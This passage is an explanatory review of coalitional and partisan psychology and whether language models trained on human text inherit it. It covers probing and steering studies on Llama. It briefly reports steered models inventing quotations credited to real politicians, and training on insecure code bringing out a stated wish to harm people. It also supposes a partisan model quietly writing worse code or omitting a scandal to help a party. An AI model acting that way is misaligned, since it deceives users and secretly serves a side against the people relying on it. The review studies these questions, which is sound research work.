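# Do Language Models Trained on Human Text Inherit Coalitional and Partisan Reasoning?

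## Coalitional psychology and the training of language models

Coalitional psychology studies how people form alliances, work out who belongs to which, and take sides. Language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting very large amounts of it. People wrote most of that text, often while arguing for a side, so the models may learn to take sides as well as learning grammar and facts.

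When a pollster describes a welfare plan to two groups of voters in identical words, but tells one group that Democrats drew it up and the other that Republicans did, the label affects their answers. *Constituents of political cognition* (Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues, 2015) cites several studies in which people's support for their party's new policies was partly independent of the policies' content.

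If a chatbot judges the plan differently under each label because of the label, it shows a partisan double standard, which means judging the same claim or act differently according to the side behind it. This is distinct from four other behaviors. The chatbot might approve of the plan under both labels because it has a political lean, meaning that its answers tend to fall nearer one party's positions. It might rate the plan more favorably once the user mentions voting Democratic, which is accommodation, a shift toward what the model infers its user wants or believes. It might correctly predict which politicians would support the plan without favoring any of them. This is alliance tracking, the ability to represent who sides with whom and to update on cues such as shared friends and enemies. Finally, a chatbot told to speak as a Republican might show in-group favoritism by treating fellow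 Republicans better than other people because they are Republicans. A model can show some of these behaviors without the others. For example, a model that leans left can still hold both parties to one standard, and a model doesn't need a political lean to adjust its answers to suit every user.

### Coalitions and the advantage of numbers

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby set out the basic account in *Coalitional Instincts*, a short essay for Edge. Tooby defines a coalition as a set of individuals whom the members or other people interpret as sharing an identity, being likely to act as one, and having joint interests to defend. People belong to a coalition only if somebody, possibly only the member, sees it that way. Left-handed people, for example, are a category, but they would become a coalition only if someone started treating them as a team.

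The evolutionary argument starts with fights. Among elephant seals, one dominant male can keep the others from mating because the second- and third-ranked males, who could beat him together, can't coordinate. In a species that can coordinate, two beat one and three beat two, so each side gains by recruiting more members and holding them together better than its rivals do. An individual without allies is then at everyone else's mercy. Tooby concludes that selection favored minds equipped to form, recognize, defend and sometimes desert coalitions.

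One consequence concerns what people say and write. A member has to show support for this group over its rivals, and a plain truth is useless for that purpose, since any honest person might state it whatever their loyalties. An exaggerated or odd claim works better, because outsiders have no reason to make it. On this account people enjoy flattering their own side and misrepresenting the other, and public argument looks more polarized than the actual disagreement over policy. (Alliance theory, the claim by Pinsof, Sears and Haselton that political belief systems follow from alliances and not from abstract values, takes this line of thought further.)

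Tooby's Edge essay presents an argument but no data, and nobody can rerun the ancestral conflicts it describes. Experiments can test the narrower questions of whether people track alliances without being asked to, and whether they stop using an old cue to alliance once it no longer predicts who sides with whom.

### Who said what

People may not know, or may not admit, that they sort strangers by race or party, so psychologists use a memory test that Taylor and colleagues developed in the 1970s, called the memory-confusion or "who said what" protocol. Participants are told to form impressions of people in a conversation. They see photographs one at a time, each with a sentence that the person pictured supposedly said. They then spend a minute on an unrelated task, which keeps them from rehearsing the last few sentences. Finally, in a surprise memory test, they see all the faces together and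 match each sentence, shown one at a time in random order, to its speaker.

People make many mistakes when matching 24 sentences to eight speakers, and researchers use those mistakes as data. In *Can race be erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) explain the logic with the feuding families of Verona. Someone who categorizes people by family will attribute one Capulet's words to another Capulet more often than to a Montague, while someone who ignores family will confuse members of different families as readily as members of the same one. Researchers score a category by subtracting between-category errors from within-category errors, after correcting for the different number of faces available for each kind of error. From these scores they compute an effect size, r, which is near 0 when people ignore the category and approaches 1 when they rely on it heavily.

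Kurzban and colleagues used the test to ask why people notice race. Earlier studies had found that people sort strangers by race, sex and age in every setting tested. Kurzban and colleagues argued that people could plausibly have evolved to notice sex and age, but not race, because ancestral foragers traveled on foot and would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to count as another race. They proposed instead that people track coalitions, and use race as one cue to coalition in societies where it predicts who sides with whom. If so, people should sort less by race in settings where it doesn't.

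Their participants, undergraduates in California, watched eight young men from two rival basketball teams trade hostile remarks about a fight the season before. Each team had two Black and two white players. In the first experiment, with 55 participants, all the men wore the same jersey, so only remarks such as "you were the ones that started the fight" revealed the teams. Participants still sorted the men by team (r = 0.31), but much more strongly by race (r = 0.67). In the second experiment, with 52 participants, each team had its own jersey color. Sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. With a new set of photographs, sorting by race fell further, from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the teams mixed men and women instead of Black and white players, sorting by sex fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. These effects appeared after less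 than four minutes of exposure to the teams.

The result became one of the best known in evolutionary psychology, but it is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014) repeated the race experiments online with 463 people, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. Jersey colors again reduced sorting by race, but the effect size for the reduction was only 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original pairs of experiments.

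Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct...*, identified a worse problem that had gone unnoticed for almost twenty years. Race did not predict team membership in either of the original conditions, and only the jerseys changed, so the comparison measured the effect of adding shirt colors. Testing the hypothesis required a different baseline, how much people sort by race when there are no teams. The usual correction for chance errors was also faulty, and Bor (2018), in *Correcting for base rates in multidimensional “Who said what?” experiments*, supplied a better one.

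Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students in ten conditions. Without teams, r was 0.75 for sorting by race and 0.80 for sorting by sex. When the speakers belonged to rival teams, sorting by race dropped to 0.53 in a soccer version and 0.49 in a basketball version, while sorting by sex was at 0.82 and 0.71. In a third version, the team shirts stayed visible during the memory test, and sorting by race disappeared. But that version deliberately let participants match shirts to statements, which can reduce sorting by any other category, and sorting by sex also fell, to 0.62. The results supported the hypothesis, and this is the study to cite for it.

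Basketball players who threaten each other are easy to see as members of rival teams. Most supporters of a political party never meet, so people may not see them as a team. Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues tested whether they do in a 2015 study with 491 undergraduates in nine conditions. Eight speakers in gray T-shirts commented on topics such as health care, gun control and taxation. In the partisan conditions, four wore a Democratic donkey button and four a Republican elephant, and each expressed a view typical of that party. The speakers never attacked or answered one another. In the baseline conditions, the buttons showed scrambled shapes, and the speakers voiced a general worry about the topic without the partisan remedy. The faces differed in race, sex or age, and these differences always cut across party.

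A participant who saw both buttons and partisan statements during the memory test could have matched one to the other without remembering anything. To prevent this, the researchers showed only the buttons in the test for one partisan condition and only the partisan statements in the test for the other. The effect sizes were as follows.

| Faces differed in | Sorting by that trait, no parties | With parties, buttons at recall | With parties, statements at recall | Sorting by party (buttons; statements) |
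|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.30; 0.68 |
| Sex | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.40; 0.79 |
| Age | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.39; 0.74 |

People sorted the speakers by party in all six partisan conditions and ignored the scrambled buttons, so a difference in color alone does not explain the sorting. Sorting by race fell, while sorting by sex and age did not change significantly. This is evidence against the explanation that attention to party reduces attention to every other trait. The study used the older error correction, so the exact effect sizes are less reliable than the pattern, but the pattern agrees with what Pietraszewski later found using the improved correction. It also agrees with an experiment on cooperation in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014), in which speakers described their work for two charity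 groups. This cut sorting by race almost in half for male faces and eliminated it for female ones, even though everyone wore the same gray shirt.

So a badge and an opinion about taxes are enough for people to assign a stranger to a side, even when nobody asks them to and they see no conflict. The experiments don't show how much of this tendency comes from natural selection and how much each participant learned from years of watching who sides with whom. A learner with no evolved machinery for tracking alliances might behave in much the same way if it had enough evidence about them.

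### Favoritism without a conflict

Keeping track of sides is different from favoring one, and the students in the basketball experiments belonged to neither team. Some thirty years earlier, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, had asked how little it takes for people to favor their own group. The best-known evidence at the time came from Sherif's studies of boys at a holiday camp, where, as Tajfel and Turner (1979) point out, the camp authorities had arranged an open contest that one group had to lose. Tajfel wanted to study favoritism without such a contest.

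*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, or picked their favorites among paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was, for example, an overestimator or a member of the Klee group, but they had assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group, and the groups never met. Psychologists call a group defined by an arbitrary label, with no shared history or interests, a minimal group.

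Each boy then divided money between other anonymous boys, identified by group, by choosing from a grid of paired payments. He could not pay himself. The grids let the experimenters separate motives that usually go together. Suppose, hypothetically, that one option gives 12 to a member of the boy's own group and 14 to a member of the other group, while another gives them 8 and 3. A boy who wants the most money for everyone, or the most for his own group, chooses the first option. A boy who wants his group to get more than the other group chooses the second, even though his own group gets 4 less.

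The boys favored their own groups. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) report in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* that the wish for the greatest joint profit had no significant effect on the boys' choices, while the wish for the most profit for their own group had some effect. They found that the clearest influence was the wish for the largest gap between the groups, even when that meant giving up other advantages.

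The samples were small and came from one English city. The dot experiment had 64 boys, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, and the painting experiment had 48, according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*. Later studies have nonetheless found the same basic effect. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, Rahal and Spuntrup's *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) found favoritism toward minimal groups in every country studied, though its strength varied between societies. An earlier comparison had found more of it in the United States than in Japan.

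Why it happens is less settled. Tajfel and colleagues discussed their result in terms of norms, particularly a general norm in some societies about how to treat outsiders. A 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton gives this some support. Prompting people to think about loyalty or competition increased the bias, and stressing equality decreased it. If norms are part of the explanation, people learned at least that part from one another, and a good deal of that teaching happens in writing.

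### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages that reward different things. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model receives text from websites, books, forums, news and computer code, cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

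The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true or fair. A model lowers it by predicting what comes next, whether the text is a party pamphlet or a rebuttal of that pamphlet.

A model that has had only this training is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the prompt is only a question about whether the state should raise the minimum wage, a base model may answer it, but it may equally produce more exam questions, a union leaflet or an angry forum thread, depending on what the preceding words make likely. It has no settled voice of its own, so any opinion it expresses mostly reflects the kind of author the prompt suggests.

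Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect conversations in which the assistant replies the way they want, then train the model to predict those replies. As before, the model learns by predicting text, but the text now comes from one kind of speaker, helpful and usually polite, and the model learns to answer as that speaker by default. Researchers call such a character a persona. A user can often add another persona on top of the trained one by telling the model to speak as, for instance, a conservative farmer from Ohio.

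The next stage is preference training, in which the model writes two or more replies to the same request and a human rater, or another model following written guidelines, picks the best. Developers often use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each reply. They fit the scores so that the gap between two of them predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other. If reply A scores r(A) and reply B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73%. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then shifts the assistant toward replies that score well. Other methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly. Many developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can grade, such as writing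 code that must pass tests.

At this stage, training moves the model toward the answers raters prefer, whether or not anyone intended that. On abortion, those could be balanced answers or answers that agree with the raters' own views.

A researcher who finds a disposition in an assistant can therefore look for it in the base model it came from. If the base model also shows the disposition, pretraining was enough to produce it. If only the assistant shows it, post-training is the more likely source, although post-training can also bring out something the base model had learned but seldom displayed. The comparison is difficult because base models don't reliably answer questions, so researchers have to infer their tendencies from the probabilities they assign to different continuations. Recent web text complicates it further, because it contains so much chatbot output that a base model may already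 have learned to imitate an assistant.

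## Alliance theory and its rivals on where partisan beliefs come from

Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, points out that in the United States a person's beliefs about abortion help predict their beliefs about climate change and the minimum wage. No obvious line of reasoning connects these topics. Many political psychologists think values connect them, so that someone who cares a lot about equality adopts a whole set of left-wing positions. Alliance theorists think people first side with certain groups and then adopt whatever principles help those groups. Depending on which view is right, a language model trained on political text might learn a fairly stable set of values, or a habit of invoking a value only when doing so helps favored groups.

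In *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton argue that political alliances differ between countries and periods, and that belief systems vary with them. In a 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Evolutionary Origins of Political Ideology*, Pinsof had already worked out much of the argument and tested parts of it on survey data.

### How people choose allies

If allies decide who wins conflicts, people need ways to tell who would make a good ally. Pinsof names three cues. The first is similarity, since people who share beliefs and customs find it easier to work together. The second is transitivity, or having the same friends and enemies. Someone whose friends all get along rarely has to choose between them, and an ally who shares your enemies is less likely to desert you for one of them. The third is interdependence (the dissertation calls it "instrumentality"), meaning each side needs the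 other to reach its goals, as members of a party need one another to win an election.

These cues can conflict. Gallup found that Republicans' support for Vladimir Putin rose from 12% to 32% between 2015 and 2017, as Donald Trump rose to power and began praising Putin. Pinsof reads this as transitivity, with Republicans warming to a friend of their friend. The poll can't prove that Trump's praise caused the change, but general distrust of foreigners would not have predicted it.

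Transitivity also helps explain how odd coalitions could start small and grow. In Pinsof's sketch of American politics, educated, secular white people and African Americans shared a rival in poorer Christian white people. Wealthy businesspeople and poorer white people shared a rival in poor African Americans. Each pair therefore had a reason to ally, and the two alliances look much like the Democratic and Republican parties. Latinos and women might have moved toward the Democrats too once the party had a reputation for defending African Americans, because they saw themselves as similarly marginalized.

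Different alliances could have formed. Many African Americans are Christians, and poor people of all races have some interests in common. If one of those ties had been a little stronger early on, later groups would have faced different friends and enemies, and today's parties might combine quite different positions. Pinsof offers this history as hypotheses and does not test them.

### How people defend allies

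People support their allies in arguments as well as in fights. Pinsof describes several biases that would help them do this and finds each one on both the left and the right.

Perpetrator bias means playing down the harm that an ally does, and even a trivial connection can produce it. In the experiments Pinsof reviews, people judged someone's unethical behavior less harshly after learning that they shared a birthday with the person, or after experimenters put both of them in the same arbitrary group. Conservatives are less likely than liberals to hold the American military responsible for unintended civilian deaths, but they do not excuse Iraqis' transgressions against American forces. During Bill Clinton's adultery scandal, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to see a right-wing conspiracy, and they continued to regard Clinton as moral. Liberals judge scandals more harshly when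 the culprit is a corporate chief executive, so they are not lenient toward powerful people in general.

Victim bias means exaggerating the harm that allies suffer. In a 2009 Pew survey, 34% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans thought that atheists faced a lot of discrimination, while 23% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans thought that evangelical Christians did. We can't tell from these figures who is exaggerating, because either party could be right about either group. But they are evidence against the idea that one party simply cares more about discrimination.

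Attributional bias means crediting allies' successes to their character and blaming their failures on circumstances, while doing the reverse for rivals. Conservatives tend to blame poverty on a lack of effort. Yet Republicans are also more likely to believe that immigrants take Americans' jobs, and so to blame outside forces for the troubles of working-class white people, who are an important part of the party's vote. Liberals tend to blame poverty on circumstances, but when police officers shot a cougar that had escaped from a zoo, liberals were more likely than conservatives to blame the officers' character. The same researchers found that liberals and conservatives gave similar explanations for why a doctor tripped.

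A party's supporters have to defend many groups, and an argument that helps one of them may hurt another. So a supporter might call for personal responsibility when discussing people on welfare and for protection from foreign competition when discussing factory workers. Pinsof's best illustration comes from Tetlock and colleagues (2000), who asked whether an insurer should charge the same premiums in a high-risk neighborhood as elsewhere. When they described the neighborhood as mostly African American, liberals supported equal pricing nearly twice as much as conservatives did. When they described it as mostly white, the difference was not statistically significant.

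The liberals may still have been acting on a principle, since a person who wants to avoid adding to the effects of past racism has a consistent reason to treat the two neighborhoods differently. Pinsof replies that liberals and conservatives are equally willing to discriminate against each other when judging job applicants, where that history doesn't apply. This shows that a dislike of discrimination restrains liberals no more than conservatives when the target is a political opponent, but it doesn't explain why the liberals in the insurance study answered as they did.

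### Pinsof's test on survey data

To compare loyalties with values directly, Pinsof used the 2016 American National Election Study, a nationally representative survey of 4,271 respondents. The measure of values was egalitarianism, based on agreement with four statements, such as that the country would have many fewer problems if people were treated more equally. The measure of loyalties was feelings toward groups and politicians, mostly rated on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For African Americans, Pinsof used the symbolic racism scale, which includes, for example, a question about whether Black people could be as well off as white people if they tried harder. For Christians, he combined thermometer ratings with questions about whether Christians are violent or patriotic and how much discrimination they face.

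Pinsof then took eight policies related to equality and chose the relevant groups for each. For gay marriage, these were gay men and lesbians, Christians, the two parties, and liberals and conservatives. Pinsof used regression, which estimates how well some answers predict others, to measure how much of the variation in policy views egalitarianism and group feelings each explained. Pinsof also put both predictors into one model to see how much each one's effect shrank when the other was included. If egalitarianism produces both group feelings and policy views, accounting for egalitarianism should greatly weaken the link between group feelings and policy views. If loyalties instead produce both egalitarianism and policy views, accounting for loyalties should greatly weaken the effect of egalitarianism.

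| Policy | Variation explained by group attitudes | Variation explained by egalitarianism | Fall in group effect, controlling for egalitarianism | Fall in egalitarianism's effect, controlling for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | 50.3% | 18.0% | 5% | 85% |
| Government health insurance | 33.1% | 19.0% | 16% | 65% |
| Government aid to African Americans | 45.3% | 21.7% | 7% | 79% |
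| Affirmative action | 25.7% | 10% | 5% | 90% |
| Gay marriage | 40.8% | 7.0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gay adoption | 30.4% | 3.8% | 0% | 80% |
| Higher taxes on millionaires | 16.5% | 9.2% | 18% | 53% |
| Reducing income inequality | 23.6% | 17.4% | 27% | 50% |

Group attitudes had a larger effect than egalitarianism on every policy, even the one explicitly about inequality. On average, controlling for group attitudes cut the effect of egalitarianism by 75%, while controlling for egalitarianism cut the effect of group attitudes by only 10%. Egalitarianism still had a statistically significant effect of its own on six of the eight policies, though it was often tiny.

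The comparison somewhat favored group attitudes, however. Egalitarianism was a single score from four questions, while group attitudes were three to five separate scores, and extra predictors can only raise the share of variation explained. Some of the group-attitude scores also come close to measuring support for the policy itself. The strongest predictor of support for the Affordable Care Act was a respondent's feelings about Barack Obama, and many people must have disliked Obama because of that law. The symbolic racism scale includes a statement that Black people should work their way up "without any special favors." Pinsof dropped this statement from the analysis of affirmative action because the two might overlap, but kept it in the analysis of government aid, where the survey asked whether the government should help Black people or they should help themselves.

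A larger problem is that the results also fit a version of the values-first view. Caring about equality may make people warm to poor people and cool toward big business, and these feelings may then shape their views on tax. If so, controlling for the feelings would remove most of the effect of egalitarianism, because it works through them. Pinsof considers this possibility and rejects it, mainly because of Goren (2005), which followed the same people over time. It found that changes in party identification led to later changes in egalitarianism, but not the reverse. This is better evidence about which comes first than anything in the table, although it concerns loyalty to a party rather than to the groups within it.

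### The case for values

Values-first theorists disagree about which values matter. According to moral foundations theory, liberals rely more on intuitions about fairness and care, and conservatives more on loyalty and authority. According to social dominance theory, people differ in how much they want their own group to dominate others. In both theories, people's moral outlook helps determine which groups they like.

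In *The Full Equation*, a commentary on *Strange Bedfellows*, Pliskin (2023) objects that inconsistency is a normal part of having morals. Only 32% of Republicans think women should generally be able to get an abortion in the first three months, but 76% would allow it after a rape. Few people would conclude from this that Republicans have no moral view of abortion. Pliskin argues that alliances are one influence among several, and that how much they matter depends on the person, the issue and the political system. All the evidence for alliance theory came from the United States, where two parties compete for almost every office and each has to hold together a very broad coalition. Voters who can choose among many small parties should have less need to defend unlikely allies.

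In an experiment that challenges alliance theory more directly, Hoenig, Pliskin and De Dreu (2023) had people play a game in which each player chose how much to pay into a shared fund. The group did best if everyone paid in, but each player did best by keeping their money and benefiting from the others' contributions. Left-leaning players contributed more than right-leaning ones when the fund paid all members equally, but not when it paid them unequally. The game didn't involve groups that players might side with politically, such as police officers or Christians, so loyalty to such groups is an unlikely explanation for the result. A preference for equality is a plausible one.

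Pinsof cites a finding that points the other way. Norton and Ariely (2011) asked 5,522 Americans to choose between imaginary societies with different distributions of wealth. Republican and Democratic voters had similar preferences, but when asked about the ideal distribution for the United States, Democrats wanted more equality. Taking familiar groups out of the question therefore removed the partisan difference in one study but not in another. Some, but probably not all, of the usual partisan gap over equality seems to depend on who would benefit.

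Brandt and Cassario, in *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, compare alliance theory with the worldview conflict hypothesis, which says that people dislike groups whose attitudes and values seem to clash with their own. The two are hard to separate because groups that share your values usually also vote with you. Muslims in the United States are an exception, because Americans see them as fairly conservative but most of them vote Democratic. Worldview conflict therefore predicts that Democrats should dislike Muslims more than Republicans do. But Republicans dislike them more, as alliance theory would suggest.

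Brandt and Cassario studied 16 groups in the same 2016 election survey. For each group, they calculated how strongly a respondent's partisanship predicted dislike of it. They then predicted that number from how conservative people thought the group was and from the share of its two-party vote that went to Trump. Both worked about equally well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.81, and each still contributed when both were in one model. Perceived ideology gave poor predictions for Muslims and poor people, and voting gave poor predictions for feminists, liberals and rich people, among others.

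Sixteen groups is a small sample, and people may infer a group's values from its politics or the reverse. A better test would vary the two independently, for instance by describing an unfamiliar group that shares a person's values but supports the other party. Brandt and Cassario mention an experiment by Bai, on candidates instead of groups, in which shared ideology typically mattered more than shared party. The evidence so far gives good support to the claim that alliances shape which values people apply, and to whom, but the stronger claim that values explain little or nothing looks wrong.

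### Biased reasoning or different beliefs

Party loyalty may shape beliefs without making people reason badly. Williams asks whether partisans engage in motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they want, or whether they try to be accurate but disagree because they started from different beliefs and trust different sources.

The experimental evidence for bias looks strong at first. Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in which people judged near-identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. Both Democrats and Republicans judged the information more favorably when it suited them. In one well-known example, Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, and that their judgments depended on whether they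 believed the protest was against abortion or for gay rights, even though the protesters' behavior was the same.

Critics reply that wanting something to be true usually goes together with already believing it. If experience has taught you that your side's protesters are peaceful, it is reasonable to interpret an unclear shove as an accident. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes the point exact:

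P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both think there is a 50% chance that crime is falling, and then a Democratic-leaning newspaper reports that it is. The Democrat trusts the paper and thinks it would print the story 80% of the time if crime were falling and 20% if it weren't, so by Bayes' theorem the Democrat's estimate rises to 80%. The Republican thinks the paper would print the story 80% of the time either way, so the Republican's estimate stays at 50%. They now disagree, although neither has reasoned toward a preferred answer. The same reasoning applies to people who back a policy because their party does, since deferring to a party you trust can be a sensible shortcut.

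Williams accepts that most existing experiments can't rule this out. He also accepts that partisans often change their minds when they see good evidence, which seems to count against the idea that they ignore the truth. But he argues that motivated reasoning is still the better explanation. In his account, people who identify with a party become motivated to argue for it, so they come to think like its press secretary. A press secretary can't simply make things up, because nobody would believe it, but can choose which facts to stress and how to explain the awkward ones.

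The best support for this mechanism comes from outside politics. When experimenters randomly assign people to argue for a position, their private beliefs move toward it, even if they had no previous stake in the matter. Random assignment means the two sides start with the same beliefs on average, so the later difference in their beliefs must come from the assigned role. These experiments show that having to argue for something can bias belief, but not how much this happens among ordinary voters.

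Williams's case about voters relies on patterns that he thinks the critics can't easily explain. During the Iraq war, a sample of Democrats and Republicans came to agree on how many Americans had died and that no weapons of mass destruction had been found, but they disagreed about whether the number of deaths was high and why there had been no weapons found. This is what a press secretary would do, but earlier trust in the government could produce some of the same disagreement. Partisans also follow the news more closely when it is good for their party. Trust doesn't explain this as well, because people who only wanted the truth would have just as much reason to read a trusted newspaper when the news was bad for their party. Still, people may avoid bad news because it upsets them, and that motive is different from wanting to argue for the party.

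The press secretary theory has trouble explaining some of the evidence too. Partisans sometimes avoid learning what the other side thinks, whereas a good advocate would want to know. Williams admits that this fits the theory poorly and suggests that people may also hold beliefs to show loyalty. The theory is also hard to refute if both stubbornness and open-mindedness count in its favor. It would count against the theory if partisans regularly accepted facts that hurt their party without finding some new way to excuse the party.

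To separate motives from prior beliefs, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed. Williams suggests using topics on which people have no prior beliefs, measuring those beliefs and ruling out their influence, or changing people's goals directly. For example, an experimenter could ask people to estimate how crime changed under a president, giving a figure they think is as likely to be too high as too low. Each person then receives a randomly assigned anonymous message, which may be true or false, that the real figure is higher or lower than their estimate. Someone who only cares about accuracy should find the two messages equally believable, because their own estimate implies that both are equally likely to be true. If Democrats and Republicans each put more faith in the message that favors their party, neither prior beliefs nor trust in a familiar source can explain it.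 Williams cites Thaler (2022), who set out to separate prior beliefs from motives and found what Williams considers compelling evidence of partisan motivated reasoning.

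## The argument that models inherit these dispositions

A language model has no party to defend and no allies to lose, so the evolutionary account of partisanship doesn't apply to it directly. The case for expecting partisan reasoning from a model anyway rests on its training text, and it needs four premises:

1. Human text records coalitional behavior.
2. To predict that text well, a model has to represent which side people are on and how they argue for it.
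3. What the model represents shows up in the assistant's own conduct.
4. Post-training doesn't remove it.

The step from representing partisans to behaving like one is the weakest.

### From partisan text to a partisan assistant

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) lists laws, treaties, legal disputes, political speeches and journalism among the contents of training text. In much of this material, people are arguing for a side. But the paper also points out that the text is full of everyday cooperation, politeness and mutual aid, and a great deal of the rest is manuals, recipes and computer code. Partisan writing could therefore be a small share of the whole, but a model's response to a prompt about abortion depends most on what people have written about abortion, and much of that takes a side.

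Predicting what people will say often requires knowing what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a story produced with the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In it, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to track what each character wants and knows. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) extends the idea to politics, interpreting earlier findings as evidence that models map demographic details to plausible beliefs and choices.

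A skeptic could reply that a model can do this without any idea of sides, because word choice often reveals party. An American who writes "death tax" instead of "estate tax" is probably a Republican. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for more than these word cues inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and recorded the numbers that each of its 32 layers computed. For each layer, Tam then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the tweeter's party from those numbers alone. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 in the first few layers and reached 0.935 at layer 18.

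A probe could reach that high score just by picking up on vocabulary. Tam got better evidence by changing the numbers at layer 18 while the model was writing, to push it toward one party or the other. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer health system when pushed left, and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It also invented quotations and credited them to real politicians and organizations, often ones on the matching side. Some pushes had the wrong effect, such as one to the right that produced an attack on Trump when the prompt was about adding judges to the Supreme Court. Still, the model had evidently learned more than slogans, since it connected party with positions, tone and people.

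Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model a large repertoire of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Representing partisans doesn't by itself make a model partisan, but on this view the assistant is made from the same material as the partisans. Claude models have sometimes written as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies." Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Some features inside the models are also active when people in the training text are being sarcastic or flattering, and boosting those features makes the assistant sarcastic or flattering too. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same theory,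 concludes that human-like behavior "appears to be the default."

The evidence suggests that assistants draw on human characters, but it does not show that partisans are among them. Referees and librarians are also human, and they are expected to keep politics out of their work. Assistants could still acquire partisan habits, because training a model to show one trait seems to bring related traits with it. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a wish to harm people, and Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. By the same reasoning, if raters reward answers typical of one party's supporters, the assistant might pick up those supporters' other habits, such as excusing their own politicians. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it.

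In a companion study, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam tested whether post-training removes partisanship by giving 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we." The assistant version described both organizations from the outside, and on contested policies it tended to set out several points of view. Its answers no longer seemed partisan, but the direction that separates the parties was still there inside the assistant, and Tam had used it to push the assistant left and right. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without deleting it.

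An assistant needs some such structure to explain what each party thinks, so its survival is a problem only if ordinary use can reconnect it. Tam argues that hints about a user's politics might do this, but the steering experiments changed the model's internal numbers directly, which users can't do by chatting. The experiments also tested just one small model from 2024.

### Four things "inherit" could mean

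Suppose a newspaper catches a senator taking bribes. A model has knowledge of partisanship if it can predict that the senator's party will call the story a smear and that the other party will demand a resignation. It can imitate partisanship if it writes a convincing speech by a loyal supporter when a user asks for one. It is partisan by default if, without being asked, it goes easier on this senator than on an equally corrupt one from the other party. And if it has a motive to help the party, it will look for ways to do so. It might leave the scandal out of a summary of the week's news, or give worse help to a reporter investigating it.

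Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Tam's probe shows knowledge, and the base model's essay in the Heritage Foundation's voice shows imitation. The assistant's balanced answers count against partisanship by default, at least on open-ended prompts. A model can also represent more than it reports: when Tam simply asked Llama which party had posted each tweet, it was right only 64.4% of the time. (Many of the tweets had no political content, which held that figure down.)

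Motive is the hardest to establish. Real partisans change tactics when the old ones stop working, but a model that predicts partisans well will also predict that change. It would be more convincing if a model helped one side where there is little human text to copy and training rewards the opposite, for example by quietly writing worse code for the other side's campaign software.

### What averaging does to partisanship

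Even if all four premises are true, a model may be much less partisan than the people it learned from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that training teaches a model to mimic a group of people, not a single person. They describe the target of this training as a weighted average:

f̄(y | x) = Σ g(i | x) × fᵢ(y | x)

Here x is the text so far and y is a possible continuation. The term fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that writer i would continue x with y, and g(i | x) is the probability, given x, that writer i is writing.

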